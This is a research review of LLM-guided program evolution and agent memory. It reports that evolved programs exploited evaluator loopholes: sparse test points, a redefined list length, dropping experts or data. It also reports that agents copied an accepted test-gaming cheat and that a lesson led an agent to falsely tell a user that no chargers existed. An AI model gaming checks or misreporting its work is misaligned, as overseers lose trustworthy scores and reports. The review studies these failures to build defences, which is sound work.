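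A related experiment on Nikodym sets shows why a high average score over the tested primes is not enough to judge a construction. Nikodym sets are similar to Kakeya sets, but they are defined by lines through every point instead of lines in every direction. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction as code. It did, then scored slightly better than the original by using tricks that happen to work for small primes. The evaluator scored this as an improvement, although it is weak evidence of how the program performs on large primes.

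Giving the model less information sometimes produced more general programs. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that worked for a wide range of *n*, they showed the model the best earlier solutions only for small *n*. They think this encouraged the model to find the underlying idea.

### When the evaluator has a loophole

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in an evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these flaws arose because the evaluator tested only a limited number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as that a function is never negative.

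Suppose the evaluator tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

*f*(*x*) = −sin²(10π*x*)

is exactly 0 at each of those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Adding more test points makes such functions harder to find but doesn't exclude them. A bound on the slope does. If the slope of *f* is never steeper than *L* and the test points are a distance *h* apart, then every *x* is within *h*/2 of a test point, and *f* can fall by at most *Lh*/2 on the way there. Requiring *f* to be at least *Lh*/2 at every test point therefore guarantees that it is never negative. The function above has *L* = 10π, so it would need to reach about 1.57 at each point, and it fails.

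Other loopholes come from the programming language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. One participant reported that a program had created its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length. This did not require editing the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot do. Python gets an object's length by running a function that belongs to the object, and a program can define that function to return any number. An evaluator that relies on this number could count a list of ten items as having a thousand.

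Some evaluators measure the right quantity but omit a condition that seemed too obvious to state. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied three open-source systems of this kind to ten problems in computer systems research. One problem was load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, language models divided into many parts called experts, only some of which are active for each token. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which processor should run each copy. The measure of balance was the average processor load divided by the highest, so a perfectly even distribution scored 1.

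One program scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, presumably because the small remaining load was easy to balance. The researchers then required programs to include at least one copy of every expert. The search also produced a useful load balancer, which distributed the load as evenly as an AI company's own program and ran 13 times as fast (1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5).

The smallest of these errors was a few missing characters. When a language model reads a long prompt, it keeps intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache. To save space, a cache policy discards the results for tokens that seem unimportant. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each policy had to score every token and return the positions of the *k* best. The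 evaluator then measured how well the language model answered questions about the text.

The policy used a library function that rearranges all the positions so that the *k* best come last. An edit had removed the code that should then have kept only those *k*, so the policy kept every position and scored 95.6, the same as a model with its full memory. This happened in two of the four runs in one series. After the researchers restored the missing code and tested the two policies on the full benchmark with 88% of the cache discarded, they scored 68.2 and 27.0. An existing policy called ChunkKV scored 69.2.

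The system kept this careless deletion because it raised the score. Models often make such deletions, and the system discards most of them because they lower the score. Nothing about this edit suggests that the model planned to deceive the evaluator.

### How a loophole spreads

A bad reflection in Reflexion affects later attempts at one task, but in program search, a program with an undeserved high score can become the parent of much of the database.

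A program that exploits a loophole can spread quickly under the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues took from OpenEvolve. They used five islands with at most five programs each. The system chose a parent from the top 20% of an island, which is one program out of five, 70% of the time. If the program with the loophole had the highest score on its island, it would therefore be the parent of about seven in ten new programs there. After every 50 new programs, the system copied the best programs to neighboring islands, so a program could reach all five islands in two rounds of copying. OpenEvolve also puts the three highest-scoring programs into its prompts, where the model can imitate them even when it is editing a different program.

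The children usually inherit the loophole. An edit that happens to close it lowers the score, so selection tends to discard the repair. Once a cache policy keeps every token, changing how it scores the tokens has no effect on the result, so good and bad ideas get the same score and the search loses its guidance. A policy that actually discards tokens is also unlikely to overtake it, because such a policy can hardly do better than one that keeps everything.

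Poudel and colleagues saw a good program disappear this way in a longer run. After 1,073 rounds, the best program combined three measures of a token's importance and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best policy the team had developed by other means. By round 1,264, a program with the same missing code as before had taken first place with 95.6, and the search had dropped the genuine one. The researchers could report the discarded program only because they had saved the run's history.

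A search can still find good solutions when some programs exploit a loophole in the evaluator. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the circle-packing problem with and without a step that looks for such programs. Without it, some scores exceeded 10 billion. These are impossible because the total area of the circles, π·Σ*r*ᵢ², can't exceed the area of the square, which is 1, so the radii of 26 circles can add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. But when the researchers ignored every score above 3, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as in the best runs with the extra step. Their model had needed only about a tenth of its budget to match AlphaEvolve, so the loophole may have spread too late to do much damage.

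### EvoTrace: what changes during a search

A final score doesn't show which changes to the code produced it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded complete searches to find out. AlphaEvolve is proprietary, so they used four similar open systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 different programs from 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, and ten come from programming contests. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and try something different.

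The researchers sorted the edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to more than one.

| Type of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers in the code, such as the rate at which a search narrows |
| Local refinement | A detail within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A central part of the algorithm gives way to a different approach |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones |
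| Efficiency | The same result takes less computation |
| Bug fix | A mistake disappears, such as a missing check for failure |
| Pruning | A part of the program goes, and the rest stays |
| Refactor | The code has a new arrangement but the same behavior |
| External dependency | The program starts or stops using an outside library |

Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. Tuning was still more common among edits that set a new record than among edits in general. A language model labeled the edits, and its complete set of labels matched a researcher's for 74.5% of 200 edits. The team reports that agreement was poor only for outside libraries,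 so the 3.58 figure is the least reliable.

In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines restored lines that an ancestor of the program had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues call the restored lines identical to the deleted ones, but their more detailed description also includes lines that differ only in a number, a comment or spacing. One search replaced the value 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored 0.99992 four rounds later, then removed and restored it again. Some of these restorations may be sensible, since a value that failed in one program can suit a later one. But the growing share suggests that the systems often retry ideas without using the earlier result.

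Ishibashi and colleagues gave their agents a fuller record of past attempts: a database of earlier programs, scores and explanations that the agents could search themselves. It brought no clear benefit in two runs per setting. Reading the records used up part of a fixed budget, which may have canceled out any gain.

#### Repeating a breakthrough

For each of 36 moments when a run had set a new record, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none was identical to the original, and they typically scored 76% as high. The researchers conclude that repeating the prompt largely reproduces the gain but not the exact program.

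However, the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain over the parent. If a parent scored 90 and the record-breaking child scored 100, a model that returned the parent would reach 90% of the record without reproducing any of the improvement. Something like this happened on one mathematical problem, where the new programs reached 96% of the record and the team describes the pattern as a return to the parent. The experiment shows that a decent program is easy to get again from the same prompt, but it is weaker evidence about whether the breakthrough can be reproduced as easily.

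#### Retuning an earlier program

The next experiment asked how much of a run's progress simple tuning could match. Write a program as *s*(*θ*), where *s* is its structure and *θ* is the list of adjustable numbers in it. If *f* is the score, the best that tuning can do with a given structure *s*₀ is the maximum of *f*(*s*₀(*θ*)) over all *θ*. The tuning gap is then

Δ = (best score of the whole run) − max_θ *f*(*s*₀(*θ*))

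A large positive gap means the run found a better structure. A gap near or below zero means tuning the earlier program would have done as well.

The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a model list the numbers worth adjusting in each, typically about six. A standard optimization method then tried 24 combinations of values for each program. Tuning improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain was on a problem about placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The full run had scored 0.521, and an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning.

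For these mathematical tasks, a short tuning run could have achieved most of what the later rounds did. But every program tested came from the middle of a search and already contained any structure the earlier rounds had found. Tuning the starting program might have worked far less well.

The best cache policy has a similar history. Before the last run, the researchers had redesigned the search several times because it stalled or produced policies that failed at heavier compression. The last run's starting program already scored about 91.2. The run changed the program's first weight from 0.60 to 0.55 and its second from 0.25 to 0.30, left the third at 0.15, and added about 0.2 points to the score. A record that credited the whole final score to that run would be very misleading.

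#### Scoring the programs on private tests

The programming contests in EvoTrace have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determined a contestant's real result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from 30 runs on the private tests. They write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score rose while the private one fell. But in their detailed counts, three systems did: EvoX on 3 of 8 problems, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7.

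Of the 30 runs, 9 improved on both sets of tests, 9 improved on the public tests but did worse on the private ones, and 12 did not change the private result. EvoX's three losses were trivial, at 1, 3 and 45 points on the contest's rating scale. Other losses were severe, including 1,610 points for ShinkaEvolve and 1,995 for OpenEvolve. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the problem where ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, so the public score was a poor guide to which program was better.

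### Restricting what the model can edit

Cheng and colleagues found that programs exploited loopholes more often, and more subtly, when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of proposing limited edits. They give examples but no counts. In one task, the program had to place models on processors with limited memory. The language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In another task, the program had to find cheaper routes for sending data between cloud services, and it cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data.

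They recommend keeping such rules in a part of the file that the model can't change. Poudel and colleagues had tried to do this. The code that selects the last *k* positions was outside the markers showing where editing was allowed, and the model proposed limited edits rather than whole files. That code was still gone by round 1,264. The version of OpenEvolve they used did not reject edits outside the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers estimate that enforcing the markers would take about ten lines of code.

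Limited edits also have a drawback, which is that they seem to encourage small changes to numbers. On one contest problem in EvoTrace, 20% of the changed lines restored a deleted line with different numbers when a model proposed limited edits, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote whole programs. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Full rewrites would be less risky if the evaluator's rules and data were in a separate file.

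### Checking the output before scoring it

The cache policy would have failed a simple count. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to check first that a policy returns exactly *k* positions, with no duplicates, and that all of them exist in the text. Policies that keep whole blocks of tokens can't always return exactly *k* positions, so their rule is slightly looser. A program that breaks one of these rules, or the rule that every expert needs at least one copy, counts as invalid, whatever its score would have been.

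These checks take almost no time and are deterministic. They apply only to the result, so the model can use any method to solve the problem. Their weakness is that someone has to think of them. In both projects, the researchers added the rule after a program revealed the need for it.

Treating a program with one mistake as invalid can waste a useful new method. Cheng and colleagues advise giving such programs a low score instead of zero. In one case, their system repaired a program that had timed out after 600 seconds, and the repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. A system can both mark programs as invalid and give them low scores if every invalid program ranks below every valid one and can become a parent only for repair.

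### Having a second agent inspect the code

Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads every new program after the evaluator has scored it. If this agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. This inspection can catch loopholes that nobody has written a rule for.

The inspector flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-codex in one setting and 16.6% in another. It flagged none of those written by the smaller GPT-5.1-codex-mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, but the comparison covers two models on one problem, with two runs per setting. GPT-5.1-codex-mini was also the inspector throughout, so it was checking its own programs when it flagged none. However, its runs without an inspector produced no impossible scores, which suggests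 that it did exploit the evaluator less.

The evidence that inspection leads to better results is weak. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the scores of GPT-5.2-codex, but their figures show no improvement in the best valid packing. Without access to the database of past attempts, the agents reached 2.63599 both with and without inspection. With access, they reached 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without. For the smaller model, inspection used up part of the budget and the results were slightly worse. The paper doesn't report how often the inspector flagged a legitimate program or missed an illegitimate one.

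Google DeepMind added a similar agent to AlphaEvolve's interface for the study by Bäuerle and colleagues. It can examine the evaluator before the search begins, looking for weaknesses that had led to loopholes in earlier experiments. The mathematicians found it helpful, but programs that exploited the evaluator remained common, and the researchers say they have little firm evidence of how well the tool works. Participants often ran a short search, looked at what it had exploited, corrected the evaluator and started again. Many judged progress from pictures of the objects, which were much easier to check than a thousand lines of code.

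### Keeping some tests private

Overfitting needs a different remedy, because an overfitted program may follow every rule and still do badly on new inputs. Cheng and colleagues worked on a scheduler that saves money by using spot instances, cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the resulting schedulers did worse on other patterns. Using a wider range of patterns in the evaluator reduced the problem.

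More detailed feedback did not always help. When the system reported only the average cost, the best scheduler saved 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst cases raised the saving to 13.0%, but a full report on every case lowered it to 10.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, since the full report gives the model more specifics to adapt to.

Private tests can detect what remains, provided their results don't influence which programs survive. If a researcher repeatedly checks the private score and restarts the search until it improves, the private tests become part of the evaluator. Testing under new conditions is even more demanding. Poudel and colleagues tuned their best cache policy on one language model with texts of about 4,000 tokens, then tested the same weights on a second model and on texts twice as long. The policy beat the five existing methods in the comparison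 in all 12 combinations of model, text length and compression that removed at least 75% of the cache. This is good evidence that the policy transfers, though it did worse on tests of understanding long documents.

Private tests would not have exposed the policy that returned every position. A model using that policy would answer new questions as well as a model with its full memory, because the policy never discards anything.

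## Copying past attempts and ignoring written lessons, 2025 to 2026

A stored program affects the result because a computer runs it, but a past attempt or written lesson only goes into a prompt, where the model may copy, adapt or disregard it. Two research groups tested this. One found that agents copy past attempts closely, including the mistakes, and the other found that agents often disregard or misread written lessons.

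### Similar tasks, similar answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied stores that contain past tasks and the agent's output on each, with no lessons. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, in three agents:

- EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches hospital records. It worked through 2,392 questions, with four earlier questions and their code in each prompt.
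- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It had 2,000 cases and saw one earlier case each time. A prediction succeeds if it stays, on average, within a set distance of the real path.
- CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the type of attack from a long list. It had 1,200 cases and saw three earlier ones each time.

The researchers measured how closely each new task resembled the retrieved one (input similarity) and how closely the two outputs resembled each other (output similarity). For the hospital questions, they compared numerical representations of the wording, then ran the old and new code through a program that detects plagiarism. For driving, the output similarity of two paths *v*₁ and *v*₂ was

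exp(−‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²)

which is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. One passage in the paper gives the second path as the real one instead of the retrieved one. That would make this a measure of accuracy, so the code comparison is clearer evidence of copying.

For all three agents, the more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. On AgentDriver, they found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

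The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar questions usually have similar right answers. An agent that never looked at its store would show some of the same pattern. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial examples. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 cases, although the store received no new records.

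### How errors spread through a store

Each store began with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding attempts to it. The first added none, the second added all of them, and the third let a language model decide which to add. The fourth, which the paper calls human evaluation, simulated a careful person by comparing the output with the known answer. The table gives the success rate over the whole run, with the final number of records in brackets.

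| Admission rule | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| A model decides | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Compare with the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. On network attacks, results under the first three rules differed by at most eight cases out of 1,200, so the admission rule hardly mattered there unless it used the known answers.

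The best rule in every column is an outcome check. For the hospital questions, this check tested only whether the agent's output contained the right answer, not whether the code was sound. An accurate outcome check can therefore be enough to make a harmful store useful to an agent.

The model's judgment was much less accurate. For the hospital questions, the judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished. This added 1,781 new records to the store, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records had wrong answers. Accuracy still nearly doubled compared with the fixed store, presumably because a large store more often contains a close match with a right answer. In driving, the judge was instructed to look for a path that went in roughly the right direction, stayed on the road and hit nothing. Success required more than that, and the agent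 did worse than with its original 180 examples, which came from real drives.

To isolate the effect of wrong records, the researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same cases but replaced its stored predictions with the real paths. This improved performance immediately. When the agent stored every prediction, or every one the model approved, the gap between the two versions widened over the run. When it stored only predictions close to the real path, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 cases the agent did slightly better with its own stored predictions than with the real paths.

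Xiong and colleagues call the widening gap error propagation. A wrong record leads to a wrong answer on a similar task, the system stores that answer, and the next similar task has two wrong records to draw on. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time when it copies from a correct record and 90% of the time when it copies from a wrong one. Let *q*ₙ be the share of wrong records in round *n*, with each round copying only from the one before. If the system stores everything,

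*q*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9·*q*ₙ + 0.3·(1 − *q*ₙ)

The share of wrong records starts at zero, rises to 30%, then 48%, then 59%, and levels off at 75%. If a judge accepts every success and rejects half of the failures, the share levels off at one third, and the agent fails half the time. With a perfect judge, the agent fails only 30% of the time. A mediocre judge therefore helps a lot in this example, though the errors it misses still cause new ones. Errors can also return through lessons that a model writes from the recorded attempts.

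### Successful attempts that make bad examples

The next experiments removed records. One rule deleted those that the system had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The other used the results of later tasks, much as Sarukkai and colleagues did for ALFWorld trajectories. It averaged the outcomes of the tasks for which the system had retrieved a record, and deleted the record if the average was too low after about five retrievals. For the hospital questions, the threshold was 0.7 when the outcomes came from known answers, which is strict for an agent that succeeded on about 40% of questions. For driving, the rule used the average error of the later predictions instead. The published version, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes these later results as "free quality labels" because the system has to evaluate the later tasks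 anyway.

| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Known answer | Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Known answer | Low usefulness | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Known answer | Both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
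| Model | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Model | Rarely retrieved | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Model | Low usefulness | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Model | Both rules | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

The paper's formula for using both rules deletes a record only if it fails both tests. But using both rules left smaller stores than using either rule alone, so failing one test seems to have been enough for a record to be deleted.

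When the evaluator had the known answers, the agent added only records that had passed the outcome check. Deleting the least useful records still raised accuracy by 3.8 points on hospital questions and 4.3 on network attacks, so some successful attempts were evidently bad examples. The deleted records resembled the new tasks about as closely as the other records did, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less than they resembled the others. The researchers call this misaligned experience replay and suspect that such records gave the agent so little guidance that it had to rely on its own reasoning.

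This could happen in at least two ways. The stored code may be wrong but have reached the right answer by accident, for example by counting prescriptions instead of patients when each patient had one prescription. Or the code may be right for its own question but wrong for the next one, because two questions can share most of their words and still need different searches. The experiments don't separate these cases, and ranking by usefulness score doesn't require separating them, since the score lowers the rank of both.

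The usefulness score has the same two weaknesses as Sarukkai and colleagues' score: it measures only a correlation, and all the records in a prompt share the credit. AgentDriver retrieved only one record at a time, which makes credit easier to assign, but it gained just 0.9 points.

The labels also depend on the evaluator's accuracy. When a model supplied them, deleting records by usefulness lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The model's mistakes had already let incorrect records into memory, and with deletion they could also remove correct ones.

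A record's usefulness can change as the tasks change. The researchers sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another. The agents performed about as well as they had when the tasks were mixed. On the hospital questions, deleting records by usefulness alone did worse than using both rules, perhaps because a record that gave good results on the first group can keep its high score after the agent stops getting that kind of question.

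### Replacing the lesson with nonsense

None of these stores held lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested both lessons and trajectories by altering one or the other in the agent's prompt. They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory (in which several agents share a store) across 13 language models and nine benchmarks.

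For trajectories, they used three alterations:

- Empty: the heading stays and the trajectory goes.
- Shuffle: the steps appear in random order.
- Irrelevant: trajectories from unrelated tasks take the place of the retrieved ones.

For lessons, they used four:

- Empty: the heading stays and the lesson goes.
- Corrupt: error markers replace some of the words.
- Irrelevant: general remarks take the lesson's place, such as that literature has various genres.
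- Filler: strings of symbols take its place.

They also removed each kind of experience completely, heading included.

Altering trajectories often greatly reduced the success rate. With G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced the reference examples. With GPT-5.2, it fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps of the agents' own past attempts were out of order. Replacing the lessons with symbols lowered Qwen3-235B-A22B's success rate only slightly, to 77.6%.

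ReasoningBank is a better test of lessons because its prompts contain no trajectories that could distract from them. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success in all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols caused little or no loss, and sometimes a slight gain. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to these changes. The researchers conclude that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that part of the prompt. ReasoningBank also prompts the agent to discuss at each step whether to use its stored items, and this deliberation could help regardless of what the items contain.

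Six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters all depended more on trajectories than on lessons, although the larger ones succeeded more often. Size might have reduced this dependence, because in ExpeL the model writes its own lessons and a larger model should write better ones.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The paper's example of a corrupted lesson still includes the instruction to look up an exact name "to verify identity", so an agent could still follow it. The filler and irrelevant versions are fairer tests. The samples were also small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of HotPotQA questions with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by five points, so the test could have missed a real benefit of that size. The drop from 78.4% to 47.8% is about 41 of 134 tasks, which is far too large to be due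 to chance.

### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose three causes. The first is the lessons themselves, which are often vague or unsuited to the task. They looked at WebArena tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three kinds: the lesson distracted the agent from the user's request, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the website, or the agent jumped to a conclusion without checking. On shopping tasks, distraction accounted for 79% of these failures for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

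In one shopping task, the user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the request into the search box, but the page showed unrelated products. The agent then told the user that there were no Anker chargers, citing one of its lessons about searches with missing or incomplete results. Without lessons, the agent typed the same words, pressed Enter and found chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

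In another task, the agent had to find how much the user would get back for an order cancelled in 2022. Following a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, it reported $2,126.32 for an order dated October 2022, and the evaluator marked this as a failure. Without lessons, the agent opened a different order and reported $365.42, which the evaluator accepted. But another example in the same paper dates that second order to May 2023, so the user could not have cancelled it in 2022. The evaluator appears to have accepted a wrong answer, and the breakdown of failures depends on such verdicts.

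The second proposed cause is a bias in how the model processes its prompt. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of an ExpeL prompt influenced the output, using gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would change the output. Lessons had little influence in any layer of the Qwen3 models they tested. Trajectories had a moderate influence, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to look first would matter most at the start of a task and might have no measurable influence by the end.

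The third cause is that some tasks don't require experience. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62% and 48%. On the first set, it scored 63% to 65% with either altered trajectories or altered lessons. On the second, it scored 43% to 47% with altered trajectories and 44% to 47% with altered lessons. If a model already knows the answer or can work it out, neither trajectories nor lessons can help much.

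### Whether the agent used what it retrieved

The two studies agree about trajectories. Xiong and colleagues tested only stored outputs, and an agent can copy code or a path almost directly. With a lesson such as "refine the search query", the agent must still work out which query to change and how. The same agent can therefore copy an old attempt, errors included, and gain nothing from a sentence that sums it up. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study proves it, because a trajectory is also longer and more specific than a lesson. Giving agents short trajectories and equally specific lessons of the same length would help separate the effect of copying from the effects of length and specificity.

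The charger and refund examples also show that agents sometimes follow a lesson in a situation it doesn't fit. If a lesson helps on five tasks and harms five others, the success rate doesn't change, but separate counts of gains and regressions, like Lee and colleagues', would show both effects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by changes in behavior, but most of their evidence is success rates, which can hide such changes. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the wording of lessons adds little on average than that agents never act on the wording.

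For anyone checking a store of lessons, the main consequence is that a higher success rate with memory attached doesn't show that the agent used what was in it. Let *S*(lesson), *S*(filler) and *S*(none) be the success rates with the lesson, with meaningless text in its place, and with no memory section at all. Then

*S*(lesson) − *S*(none) = [*S*(lesson) − *S*(filler)] + [*S*(filler) − *S*(none)]

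The first bracket is the effect of the lesson's content, and the second is the effect of having some text there. If an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks with no memory, 45% with filler and 46% with the lesson, then five of the six points come from having text there and only one comes from the content. The original evaluations of ExpeL and ReasoningBank compared agents with and without stored experience, which measures only the sum of the two effects. *SRPO* used a better control, giving the model reflections written for other problems. The benefit of reflection disappeared, so the content did matter there. But the ordinary reflections were about the problem the model was retrying, so they could be far more specific than a lesson for new tasks.

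A usefulness score based on later outcomes also can't show whether the agent used a lesson. The false lesson about the date library could be in the prompt during ten successful repairs and earn a perfect score of 1, even if the agent never acted on it. Testing for this would require repeating some of those repairs with the lesson removed or replaced, and comparing the agent's actions as well as the results.

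### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also copy attempts that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests and told the agents to report any task they could not complete. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

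Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the cheating rate varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

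Labeling the cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, while the code shows them a method that passes when every honest solution fails. A system that stores failed attempts and labels them as failures may have a similar problem, because an agent can still copy the method.

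This team record differs from a memory because it showed other agents' work on the same problem while the team was still working on it, whereas a memory usually supplies attempts at earlier tasks. Another difference is that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the condition closest to a memory, agents saw the accepted cheat presented as their own earlier attempt at the problem, and 72 of 84 copied it. All 84 copied it when it came from a teammate.

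Two further experiments gave agents a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, with the first problem still in the prompt, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The full conversation had a much larger effect than the notes, just as trajectories had a larger effect than lessons, but the experiments also differed in whether the agent had worked on the first problem itself. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects in a shared memory.

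## Rewriting experience into general lessons, 2026: what is lost and what returns

Full records of past attempts have so far helped agents more than written lessons, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of records. Luo and colleagues point out that raw storage grows in proportion to use, and that records of particular tasks must be made more general before they can guide an agent in new situations. Consolidation addresses both problems by having a model rewrite many attempts into a few general lessons.

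A model can do this in one pass, reading all the attempts together and writing the lessons once. An agent that works every day can't wait for its last attempt, so many systems consolidate in a stream instead. After each batch of attempts, the model reads its existing lessons and the new material, then rewrites the lessons. If *B*ₜ is batch *t*, *M*ₜ is the set of lessons after it, and *C* is the model's rewriting, then

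one pass: *M* = *C*(*B*₁, …, *B*_T)

stream: *M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *B*ₜ)

When experience arrives in a stream, a lesson from the first batch goes through every later rewrite. Suppose the lesson applies only under a certain condition, and each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping that condition in the text. The chance that it remains after 100 rewrites is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### ARC-AGI Stream

In May 2026, researchers introduced ARC-AGI Stream, a test of this process. ARC-AGI puzzles show pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the Stream version, each rule combines one of six ways of selecting shapes with one of seven ways of changing them. One rule might mirror the shapes inside a frame, and another might recolor the largest shape. The agent writes a Python program for the rule, and the evaluator runs the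 program on further grids.

The agent has one store for raw records of earlier puzzles and another for lessons. It can retain a record, delete an item, or consolidate records into a lesson. In one mode the agent chooses among these actions. In another it must consolidate after every batch, and no raw record carries over to the next batch.

The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and showed them to it one at a time, each with a correct program. GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19 with the resulting lessons. When it wrote its lessons in one pass from the same material, it solved 18.

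The errors came from the rewriting. Every program in the input was correct, so a better outcome check would not have prevented them. The same problem appeared in other environments, including WebShop, where success on shopping tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.20.

### Whether choosing solved puzzles exaggerates the drop

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles. In one run it solves about 50. If researchers keep only those 50 and run the model on them again without memory, it solves about 25, so its score appears to have fallen from 100% to 50%. This effect could explain some of GPT-5.4's drop.

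The team therefore repeated its experiments ten times. It also tested a larger set, the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least five of ten runs without memory.

| Condition, 33 puzzles | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

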